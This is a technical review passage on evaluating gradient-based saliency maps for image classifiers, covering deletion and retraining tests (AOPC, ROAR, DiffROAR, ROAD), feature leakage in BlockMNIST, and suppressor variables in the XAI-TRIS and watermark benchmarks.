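Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a widely used deletion test. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by a heat-map. Starting with the highest-ranked square, they filled one square after another with random colours and recorded the score $f$ of the class that the network had originally predicted. They summarised the result as the average fall in the score over the first $L$ replacements:

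$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced 100 squares in each image, or 15.7 per cent of its area.

Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections, while the result for plain gradients depended on the images. A network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, classified new images from MIT Places and from another collection, SUN397. On the MIT Places images, deleting squares in gradient order at first lowered the score clearly more than deleting them at random. On the SUN397 images, it lowered the score less than random deletion did. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient is less informative for images unlike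 those the network was trained on.

They saw no conflict between this poor result and the success of adversarial attacks. An attack moves all the pixels in the direction given by the gradient, whereas deletion changes a few regions arbitrarily. A gradient can therefore describe the effect of small changes very accurately and still be a poor guide to which regions the prediction depends on.

The test has a serious fault. The score may fall only because an image with squares of static in it is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a 50-layer network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs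 damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the first network must have failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

Srinivas and Fleuret object to the choice of score. If $f$ is a logit, the change in $f$ is the log of the altered image's density divided by the original's, under the implicit density model. The test therefore measures how much less typical of its class the image has become, not whether the classifier would still choose that class.

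The earlier three-pixel classifier shows how far a change in the logit can differ from a change in probability. Adding $10c$ to every logit gives $A=2a+11c$, $B=b+11c$ and $C=11c$. For an image with $a=b=c=1$, the probability of A is 0.665. Setting $c$ to zero lowers the logit of A by 11 but changes no probability. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the logit by only 2, but reduces the probability of A to 0.212 and changes the label to B. The gradient of the logit of A is $(2,0,11)$, so the saliency map ranks the irrelevant pixel $c$ first. This ranking gets the best possible score on the logit-based test because the same arbitrary shift distorts both the map and the test.

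Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead. This removes the effect of the shift, but the altered images are still unfamiliar to the classifier.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues used retraining to avoid testing networks on unfamiliar kinds of images. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), uses a trained network to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the mean colour, trained five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. A good ranking should make accuracy fall steeply. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using a network.

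Hooker et al. (2019) applied the remove-and-retrain method (ROAR) to ImageNet, Food 101 (75,750 training photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 training photographs of birds). Their main finding was that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at identifying important pixels, and often worse.

This finding does not apply directly to ordinary saliency maps, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative in their main experiment. A pixel with a large negative derivative ranked last, although it would be bright in a map of absolute values. Removing 90 per cent of the pixels in this order leaves the most negative ones. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks retrained on only a tenth of the pixels in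 both experiments.

| Pixels kept | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random 10% | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| 10% with the most negative gradients | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| 10% with the most positive gradients | 57.51 | 78.82 | 67.63 |
| 10% ranked lowest by squared SmoothGrad | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |

Networks did better with pixels from either end of the signed ranking than with random pixels. This suggests that a large derivative of either sign marks a useful pixel, although the positions of the remaining pixels may also have helped. Saliency maps usually show the derivative's absolute value. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels that way, removing the top-ranked ones harmed classification slightly more than removing random ones.

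Squared SmoothGrad, in the last row, squares the derivatives for each of 15 noisy copies of the image before averaging them. Removing the pixels it ranks highest harmed classification far more than removing random ones. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages the signed derivatives and did worse than a single gradient, possibly because positive and negative values cancel. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why combining squaring with averaging helped so much, but they noticed that the masks tended to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels.

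### Comparing the brightest pixels with the dimmest

The relevance assumption compares pixels with larger gradients to those with smaller ones, but ROAR tests only what happens when the top-ranked pixels are missing. Shah and colleagues therefore retrained one network on the top-ranked $k$ per cent of pixels and another on the bottom-ranked $k$ per cent, setting all other pixels to zero. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

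$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{acc}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A positive value supports the relevance assumption, and a negative value means that the lower-ranked pixels were more useful. The expected value for a random ranking is zero. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute logit-gradient of the predicted class, as in an ordinary saliency map, and averaged the results over five runs. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used a 50-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one for ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes.

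| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive for every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and considerably higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | Close to a random ranking for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |

On Fashion-MNIST, the standard network's maps did no better than the weights of a linear classifier, which give the same ranking for every image. The robust networks' scores rose with the attack budget used in training. For a robust SVHN network, the highest-gradient 5 per cent of pixels gave accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the lowest-gradient 5 per cent.

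Standard networks' scores are less uniformly negative than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues also tested three other convolutional architectures. With a fifth of the pixels kept, DiffROAR was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121 but about 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG11. Adversarial training raised it to roughly 15 for all three, so the advantage of robust networks was consistent across these architectures.

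An appendix repeats the main test with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. DiffROAR was again negative for standard networks, this time for $k$ below about 30 per cent, and positive for robust ones. Because $p(y|x)$ determines the loss gradient, the gradient satisfies the determination claim, and an arbitrary shift in the logits cannot explain why it still ranks pixels badly in standard networks.

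In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, by contrast, networks retrained on pixels with strongly positive or strongly negative gradients did better than those retrained on random pixels. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the depth of the networks and the value that replaces a missing pixel. The replacement value is unlikely to explain the different results, since Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they used random noise instead of zeros. The disagreement is a reason not to treat the negative scores as a general property of standard networks.

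### Whether retraining still tests the original network

Retraining makes the altered test images resemble the training images, but it produces a different network from the one whose maps are being evaluated. The new network may use pixels that the original ignored. For example, a faithful map of Ross and colleagues' network for 5 by 5 images highlights the four corners. If one removed the corners and retrained, the new network could learn the rule about the top row instead, and accuracy would hardly fall. ROAR would then give a correct map a poor score.

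The same problem affects an artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining. Each input has 16 features that share a source of noise, but only four contain any signal about the label. Removing the other twelve first makes accuracy fall quickly without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy stays the same until the four informative features start to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading. But a least-squares model will generally give weight to the other twelve features too, because they help it subtract the shared noise. The original model therefore uses features that a retrained model can do without. Retraining shows which features the task requires, and these are not always the ones a particular model uses.

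Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a pixel ranking's ROAR score can improve even as the ranking loses all its information about the model. A simplified version of their example has two pixels, each black or white at random, and a label that depends only on the first. An explanation method that always ranks the first pixel higher gets a perfect score, because the label can't be predicted once that pixel is removed. The method gets this score even when the classifier it is explaining uses only the second pixel.

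Shah and colleagues acknowledge that both ROAR and DiffROAR assume that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same design learn similar features, but that evidence is weaker support here because the retrained networks also learn from different images. They also point out that neither test is useful when all the features carry the same information, since no ranking is then better than another. Partly for these reasons, they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the informative pixels were.

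### Labels hidden in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can infer the label from the hole's position, so accuracy does not fall, and the map gets a poor score because it correctly highlighted the object. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, a 2019 paper that used ROAR, mentions this cue as a weakness of the test.

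Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels' values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second only if the mask is hard to infer from the altered image. When every removed pixel is set to the same fixed colour, the mask is easy to see and the third term is close to zero.

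Rong and colleagues tested how much class information masks contain by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 per cent for full images. They tested versions of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation but not the plain gradient, so masks from an ordinary saliency map may contain more or less class information.

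Their correction makes the removed pixels harder to spot. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour, 1/12 for each diagonal one) and add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together. To test the correction, they ranked eight explanation methods in two ways, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the classifier, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so a method's rank depended almost entirely on the order of removal. With the correction, the correlation rose to 0.61.

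The corrected images are also closer to those the original network was trained on. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test remove-and-debias, or ROAD. It takes less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time. It also tests the network that produced the maps, so a retrained network can no longer distort the result by relying on other pixels.

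The planted-trigger benchmark by Yang and colleagues also reduces the leak, by filling in pixels from the clean original and so leaving no blank areas that could reveal the mask.

DiffROAR sets the missing pixels to a fixed value, so it is open to the same leak. Replacing them with random noise instead of zeros does not rule this out, because a network can also learn to recognise noise. When $k$ is 50 per cent, the top and bottom masks are exact opposites, so they must contain the same information about the label. When $k$ is smaller, the information in the two masks can differ, and the negative scores for standard networks occur below 40 per cent. Part of those scores could therefore come from low-gradient pixels whose positions reveal the class, even if their values do not.

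### Scores that improve when the map is blurred

Song and colleagues found a further bias, which also affects ROAD. They took finished maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest value nearby. Neither operation uses the image or the network, so by the data-processing inequality from information theory, neither can add information about the network to a map. If a map's score improves, it is not because the map contains more information about the network.

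The researchers compared scores before and after blurring or taking the largest nearby value on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. They used nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels, which makes 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Taking the largest nearby value improved the scores in 74 and 76, respectively. Some of the differences were small.

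Scattered missing pixels seem to do little damage because their neighbours contain much the same information. On CUB-200, removing half the pixels at random and retraining gave an accuracy of 70.99 per cent, while removing one random rectangle of the same area gave 28.15 per cent. With 90 per cent removed, the accuracies were 61.95 and 5.33 per cent, even though neither mask contained any information about a network.

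Raw gradient maps are mostly scattered specks, so these tests put them at a disadvantage whether or not the specks are faithful. The same bias may partly explain the success of squared SmoothGrad, whose masks remove whole objects. A photograph's content may well lie in regions rather than single pixels, and blurring may well make the information in a map easier to use. If so, a smoother map's better score measures how useful the map is for removing content, not how accurately it describes the network.

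The bias also complicates the comparison of robust and standard networks. The DiffROAR score depends on the original network only through the masks, so a map that cleanly separates object from background can score well no matter what the network relies on. The high scores of robust networks therefore show that their gradients highlight informative pixels, but we would need further evidence to conclude that those pixels determine the networks' decisions.

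### Plain gradients in recent benchmarks

Recent work has started to use the corrected tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on three ImageNet classifiers to limit leakage through the mask, and also measures how well the maps locate objects. But tests without any correction for leakage remain common.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain gradients with newer methods on ImageNet photographs divided into about 64 regions. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds regions in order of importance, while the deletion test starts with the full image and removes them in the same order. Each score is the network's response, scaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over the whole process. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The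 figures below are for correctly classified photographs and two 101-layer networks, an ordinary classifier and part of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with text.

| Method | Classifier, insertion | Classifier, deletion | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.210 |
| IGOS++ | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.259 | 0.193 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
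| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |

IGOS++ uses gradients to optimise a mask. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the network's response to the masked image. Greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the response most.

Gu and colleagues do not report scores for a random ranking, but we can estimate how one would compare. If the insertion and deletion tests fill in missing regions the same way, a random ranking has the same expected score in both, because the network sees random subsets of regions in each. The plain gradient's insertion score exceeds its deletion score by 0.09 for the classifier and 0.13 for CLIP, so the gradient contains some information about which regions matter. For RISE, the differences are 0.37 and 0.34, so it contains much more.

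Greedy search has an advantage in this comparison because it selects regions by nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures. RISE also has an advantage because it uses the network's outputs on images with missing regions, which the gradient does not use. The comparison therefore shows that the gradient is a poor substitute for testing large changes to the image.

There is similar evidence for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Gu and colleagues also tested a large CLIP transformer, and search methods did much better than the other methods, including plain gradients. On correctly classified images, greedy search had an insertion score of 0.843, and their improved version scored 0.868.

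In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested five explanation methods, including plain gradients, on eleven networks, including two vision transformers. They compared the maps with regions that people had marked in chest X-rays and photographs of pets. In most comparisons, larger networks' maps did not match these regions better, and some networks predicted well even though their maps hardly matched the regions. This comparison measures whether a map is plausible to people rather than whether it is faithful to the network.

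## Whether gradients pick out informative pixels when these are known

Researchers who make artificial images decide which pixels carry information about the label, so they can check whether the gradient is large at those pixels. This avoids the problems with deletion tests, which damage the image, and with regions marked by people, which show only what people find informative.

### A digit and an uninformative patch

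Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset to check their retraining results. Each image consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains a pattern of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines that is unrelated to the label. The design imitates ordinary photographs, in which objects appear in different places and backgrounds contain edges much like those of the objects.

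An 18-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero almost never changed the predicted label, so the predictions depended on the digit. Yet the logit-gradients of these standard networks were large in both blocks. Adversarially trained networks were just as accurate, and their gradients were large only on the digit. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

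As a control, Shah and colleagues trained standard networks on images with the digit always at the top. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and were small on the null block, which had the same pattern as before but was now in a place where digits never appeared. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient highlights places where informative content appears in other images, which they call feature leakage.

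They also tested whether the poor maps were left over from the random starting weights. In networks trained on four ordinary image collections, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them. The starting weights may still influence which solution training finds, and this would explain why maps differ between copies of a network.

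Another result helps to explain the control. Networks trained with the digit at the top were right only about 55 per cent of the time when it was at the bottom, barely better than guessing. They had not learned to respond to digits there, so their gradients there were small. Even a convolutional network can tell the two positions apart here, because the digits lie close to the image's border.

### The feature leakage theorem

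Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An image consists of $d$ blocks, each a short vector of numbers. One block contains the signal $yu^*$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. All the blocks contain some noise:

$$x=[\eta g_1,\;\dots,\;yu^*+\eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d],\qquad j\in\{1,\dots,d/2\}$$

The signal's position $j$ is random but always in the first half of the blocks. Each $g_i$ is a random vector of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise.

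The theorem is about a ReLU network with one hidden layer of infinite width. It relies on an earlier result that gradient descent on such a network, if it converges, converges to a max-margin classifier. This is a classifier that makes the smallest value of $y f(x)$ in the data as large as possible for weights of a fixed overall size. If $\eta<1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient in block $i$ satisfies

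$$\|\nabla_{x_i}\ell\|=c>0\ \text{ for } i\le d/2,\qquad \|\nabla_{x_i}\ell\|=0\ \text{ for } i>d/2$$

The map is therefore black in blocks that are never informative and equally bright in all the others, so it does not show which block contains the signal in this image. The theorem concerns the loss gradient, so an arbitrary shift in the logits cannot cause this.

The proof constructs the classifier, which needs only two distinct hidden units. Let $s=\sum_{i\le d/2}u^{*T}x_i$ be the total signal in the first half of the blocks. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier is

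$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s+b),\qquad b=1-\eta d/2$$

It adds up the evidence from every place where the signal might be, and does not need to locate it. The smallest example of such a sum has two places, $u$ and $v$, and the score

$$f(u,v)=u+v$$

At $u=1$ and $v=0$, both derivatives are 1, although the whole score comes from $u$ and $v$ contributes nothing.

Gradient times input would give the correct answer here, $(1,0)$, but only because the empty place is exactly zero. The null block in BlockMNIST contains lines, so its pixels are not all zero. Shah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad also highlighted the null block in standard networks.

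Occlusion, which covers a small patch and records how much the output changes, did the same. This complicates the claim that the null block is irrelevant, because the block may affect the score even if it rarely affects the label.

Shah and colleagues suggest that leakage is also the reason standard networks did badly on DiffROAR, their retraining test on photographs. Leakage can explain only part of that result. A gradient that is equally large on informative and uninformative parts of an image ranks them no better than chance, which gives a DiffROAR score near zero, but some standard networks scored clearly below zero.

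### How training produces leakage

The theorem proves that a max-margin classifier with equal gradients exists, but not that training finds it. To check whether it does, Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on noiseless images of ten numbers, with the signal always among the first five. The standard ReLU network classified every test image correctly, and its gradient was equally large on all five. A linear model's gradient was too, but it cannot vary from image to image, whereas the ReLU network's gradient could have singled out the signal.

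Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that gradient descent finds a similar sum in a related problem. Their images form $k$ clusters, each scattered around a centre $\mu_j$. The centres are equally long and perpendicular to one another, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes, $J_+$ or $J_-$. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, starting from small random weights, comes close to a multiple of

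$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j^{T}x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j^{T}x\Big)$$

Each hidden unit learns an average of all its class's features instead of a single one. Li and colleagues do not discuss saliency maps, but their finding implies that the gradient for an image from one cluster contains the centres of all the clusters in its class, with equal weight. If those centres occupy different parts of the picture, this causes leakage.

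This supports Shah and colleagues' explanation but does not complete their proof. The signals for the two labels in their model are opposite rather than perpendicular. Li and colleagues also train only the first layer and assume the number of pixels is very large, at least on the order of $k^{10}$.

They found that more detailed labels prevent the averaging. When the network is trained to predict the cluster rather than just the class, each unit learns a single feature. The resulting classifier withstands changes of a size proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of pixels, while changes proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ are enough to fool the classifier that averages. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with all ten labels also resisted attacks better than those trained with the classes merged into two. These results suggest that labelling BlockMNIST images by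 the digit's position as well as its value would reduce leakage without adversarial training, and this would be easy to test.

### Whether robustness removes leakage

In the experiment with ten numbers, adversarial training with a budget of 0.35 per number produced a network whose gradient was large only at the signal. Shah and colleagues conjecture that, for budgets close to 0.5, such training leads to a classifier of the form

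$$f(x)=\sum_{i\le d/2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\big]$$

Each place has its own pair of units, whose output is constant for values between $-1/3$ and $1/3$, so the gradient at an empty place is zero. Shah and colleagues prove that this classifier's gradient picks out the signal, but not that training produces the classifier itself.

The threshold helps against an attack because it removes most of the effect of small disturbances in empty places, which add up in a plain sum. Suppose the signal is 1, the other four places are empty, and an attacker lowers all five values by 0.35. A plain sum falls from 1 to $0.65-4\times0.35=-0.75$, which changes the label. The thresholded classifier gives $0.95-4\times0.05=0.75$, so the label stays the same.

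Yang and colleagues found that resistance to attack does not by itself remove leakage. Their comparison of gradient penalties, described earlier, used BlockMNIST and also included adversarially trained networks. They measured leakage as the Euclidean length of the Integrated Gradients attribution on the null block, averaged over images. Ideally, this score would be zero. The table also gives accuracy on unaltered images and under two kinds of attack.

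| Training | Leakage | Accuracy (%) | Under $\ell_2$ attack (%) | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12 | 73.57 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, one step | 3.324 | 99.02 | 87.48 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, many steps | 2.313 | 98.97 | 92.75 | 28.05 |
| Penalty on logit-gradient | 3.461 | 94.56 | 83.46 | 21.14 |
| Penalty on $\nabla\log Z$ | 2.259 | 93.05 | 85.41 | 29.36 |

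Penalising the logit-gradient made the network more resistant to both attacks but hardly reduced leakage. One-step adversarial training made it slightly more resistant to $\ell_2$ attacks than the penalty on $\nabla\log Z$ did, but left much more leakage. Even with the best two methods, the leakage score stayed above 60 per cent of the standard network's. Yang and colleagues also replaced ReLUs with a smooth function, which lowered the score only to 3.533, and penalised curvature, which raised it to 4.258. They conclude that sharp bends in the network's output do not cause the leakage.

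Shah and colleagues, by contrast, saw no leakage in robust networks, in either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They judged individual maps by eye, so they could have missed faint leakage, and the two groups' networks may have differed in robustness. Yang and colleagues' score also depends on the overall size of the attributions, because it does not compare the null block with the digit. A network with larger logits could score higher even if its map looked cleaner. The score uses Integrated Gradients, so it is only indirect evidence about plain gradient maps.

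### What the network would respond to and what it used

Defenders of the gradient can reply that a leaking map accurately shows how the score responds to changes in the input. In the example $f=u+v$, the derivative at the empty place is 1, so the score would rise if content appeared there. A standard BlockMNIST network would likewise respond if strokes of a digit appeared in the null block. Someone who wants to know where a sticker could change the label needs this information.

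Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but consider it misleading in an explanation. People generally use a saliency map to find the regions of a particular image that mattered most to the prediction, so they would take a bright null block to mean that the lines in it mattered. The two sides agree about what the gradient measures, but disagree about whether a map should show what the network would respond to or what it used in this image. The leaking map is correct only in the first sense, so leakage contradicts the relevance assumption but not the sensitivity claim.

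The thresholded classifier has the opposite fault, since its map correctly shows what the classifier used but doesn't show where else it would respond. With a signal of 1 in one place and nothing in another, its score is 2. Adding a second signal in the empty place would raise the score to 4, but the gradient there is zero. A clean map from a robust network may therefore be less useful for finding vulnerable places.

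What a network used is also ambiguous, because it depends on which picture we compare the image with. Compared with an empty picture, $v=0$ contributes nothing to $u+v$, but compared with a picture in which $v=-1$, it contributes 1. A value of $-1$ would have cancelled $u$ and left the classifier undecided, so the absence of contrary evidence is part of the reason for the label.

An empty region can itself be informative. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built benchmarks in which the classifier must recognise simple shapes made of four squares. In two of the tasks, one class has a T near the top left corner and the other has an L near the bottom right. *XAI-TRIS* counts the pixels of both locations as informative in every image, because an empty top left corner shows that the shape is an L. In BlockMNIST, by contrast, the null block's position does not indicate the class, because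 the block is equally likely to be at the top in either class.

### Pixels that help without being informative

With leakage, a bright pixel may contribute nothing to this prediction. A pixel may also contribute a great deal and still contain no information about the label. Stefan Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014, in work on brain imaging, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed its consequences for explanation methods. In the simplest case there are two pixels:

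$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

Here $z$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\eta$ is noise. Nobody can predict the label from $x_2$ alone. But the classifier $f=x_1-x_2$ removes the noise and is always right. Its gradient is $(1,-1)$, so the two pixels are equally bright in a saliency map.

A feature such as $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. In a photograph, part of a wall might act as one. If the lighting varies independently of the label, the wall's brightness gives no information about which object is in front of it, but a classifier can use that brightness to correct the object's pixels for the lighting.

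Wilming and colleagues also consider noise that is only partly shared. Let the noise in the two pixels have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, with only $x_1$ depending on the label. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The ratio has no upper limit, so the suppressor can be many times as bright as the informative pixel. For $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the two are almost equally bright, and using $x_2$ raises the best achievable accuracy from about 87 to 97 per cent.

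The gradient of the log-probability has the same problem, because the true $p(y|x)$ depends on both pixels. Wilming and colleagues show that removing $x_2$ increases the classifier's error, so deletion tests also count it as important and do not reveal the problem. The pixel $x_2$ would be a distractor under the definition used in the theory of robust gradients, so it is another exception to the claim that the best classifier's gradient is zero on distractors.

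The relevance assumption concerns how much a pixel matters to the prediction, and $x_2$ does matter, so the map is correct in that sense. The mistake is to infer that a bright pixel is itself evidence for the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most uses of attribution maps depend on this inference. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give importance only to features statistically associated with the label. Many methods, including the gradient, fail this requirement.

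Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence on another feature so that the output no longer depends on it. The weight alone does not show which, and the two cases call for different responses.

They also make it unclear what it means for a model to use a feature. In the two-pixel example, the output equals $z$ and is therefore statistically independent of $x_2$. If the lighting in the scene changes, both pixels change together and the output stays the same, but editing $x_2$ alone in the image file changes the output. The gradient describes the effect of such an edit. To learn how the output depends on the scene, a reader needs to know how the pixels vary together, which no method can get from the network's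 weights alone.

The remedy in the 2014 work uses the data as well as the model, by computing the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For the two pixels,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(z+\eta,z)=1,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,z)=0$$

so the suppressor disappears from the map. This version is for linear models and gives the same map for every image. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to single images and nonlinear models. They first approximate the classifier near the image with a linear model, which may come from the gradient, and then convert its weights in a similar way. On the XAI-TRIS tasks, their method gave less importance to uninformative pixels than other methods did.

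The corrected map shows where the information about the label is, but it leaves out a pixel that someone could use to manipulate the decision. When $z=1$, raising $x_2$ by more than 1 changes the label, yet the corrected map is black at $x_2$.

### Benchmarks with suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the earliest of these benchmarks, tested explanation methods on problems that a linear model can solve. It found that many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present. XAI-TRIS extends the test to nonlinear tasks, in which the shapes may move, rotate or appear in combinations. Some backgrounds have independent noise at every pixel, while others have smoothed noise, so the pixels around a shape share noise with those under it and can act as suppressors.

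Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. In most cases, the methods assigned a smaller share of the importance to the shapes when the noise was smoothed. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that does not use the network did better than nearly all the methods on two of the four tasks. Networks with acceptable accuracy on the same task could also have very different maps.

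These scores measure whether a map finds information about the label, not whether it is faithful. If a network subtracts background noise, a faithful map highlights the background and scores lower as a result. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may also rely on only some of the informative pixels, and two of their three measures partly penalise a map for leaving out the rest.

If correlations between pixels cause the problem, removing them should help. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using whitening, a linear transformation that makes the pixels uncorrelated while each new value still corresponds to an original pixel. Three of the five transformations they tried brought the average scores for smoothed noise almost back to those for independent noise. The improvement varied by explanation method and network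 type. They had to train new networks on the transformed images, so, as with robust training, the better maps explain a different classifier.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar test with photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in one training set, to half of each in a second, and to none in a third. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. The probability that they scored a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph was 0.92 on test images watermarked in the same proportions, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. For networks trained on the second set, it was 0.89 on both sets of test images.

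Clark and colleagues then compared the average importance in the watermarked area with the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever set the network had been trained on. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect conspicuous features of the image rather than what the network has learned.

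The watermark study tested five methods but not the plain gradient, and part of the result may not apply to the plain gradient. Reversing the coding so that dark pixels had high values made Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients) and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation give the watermark less importance instead of more. The plain gradient does not multiply by pixel values, so it is less exposed to this effect.

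A saliency map that highlights the watermark isn't always wrong, either. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, but it also made them slightly less accurate, so they did respond to it. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class may use it as a suppressor, to recover the picture underneath. A faithful map could therefore highlight the watermark both in this network and in one that had learned it as a shortcut, and no one could tell the two networks apart from their maps.

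## Whether the maps let people predict or correct a classifier

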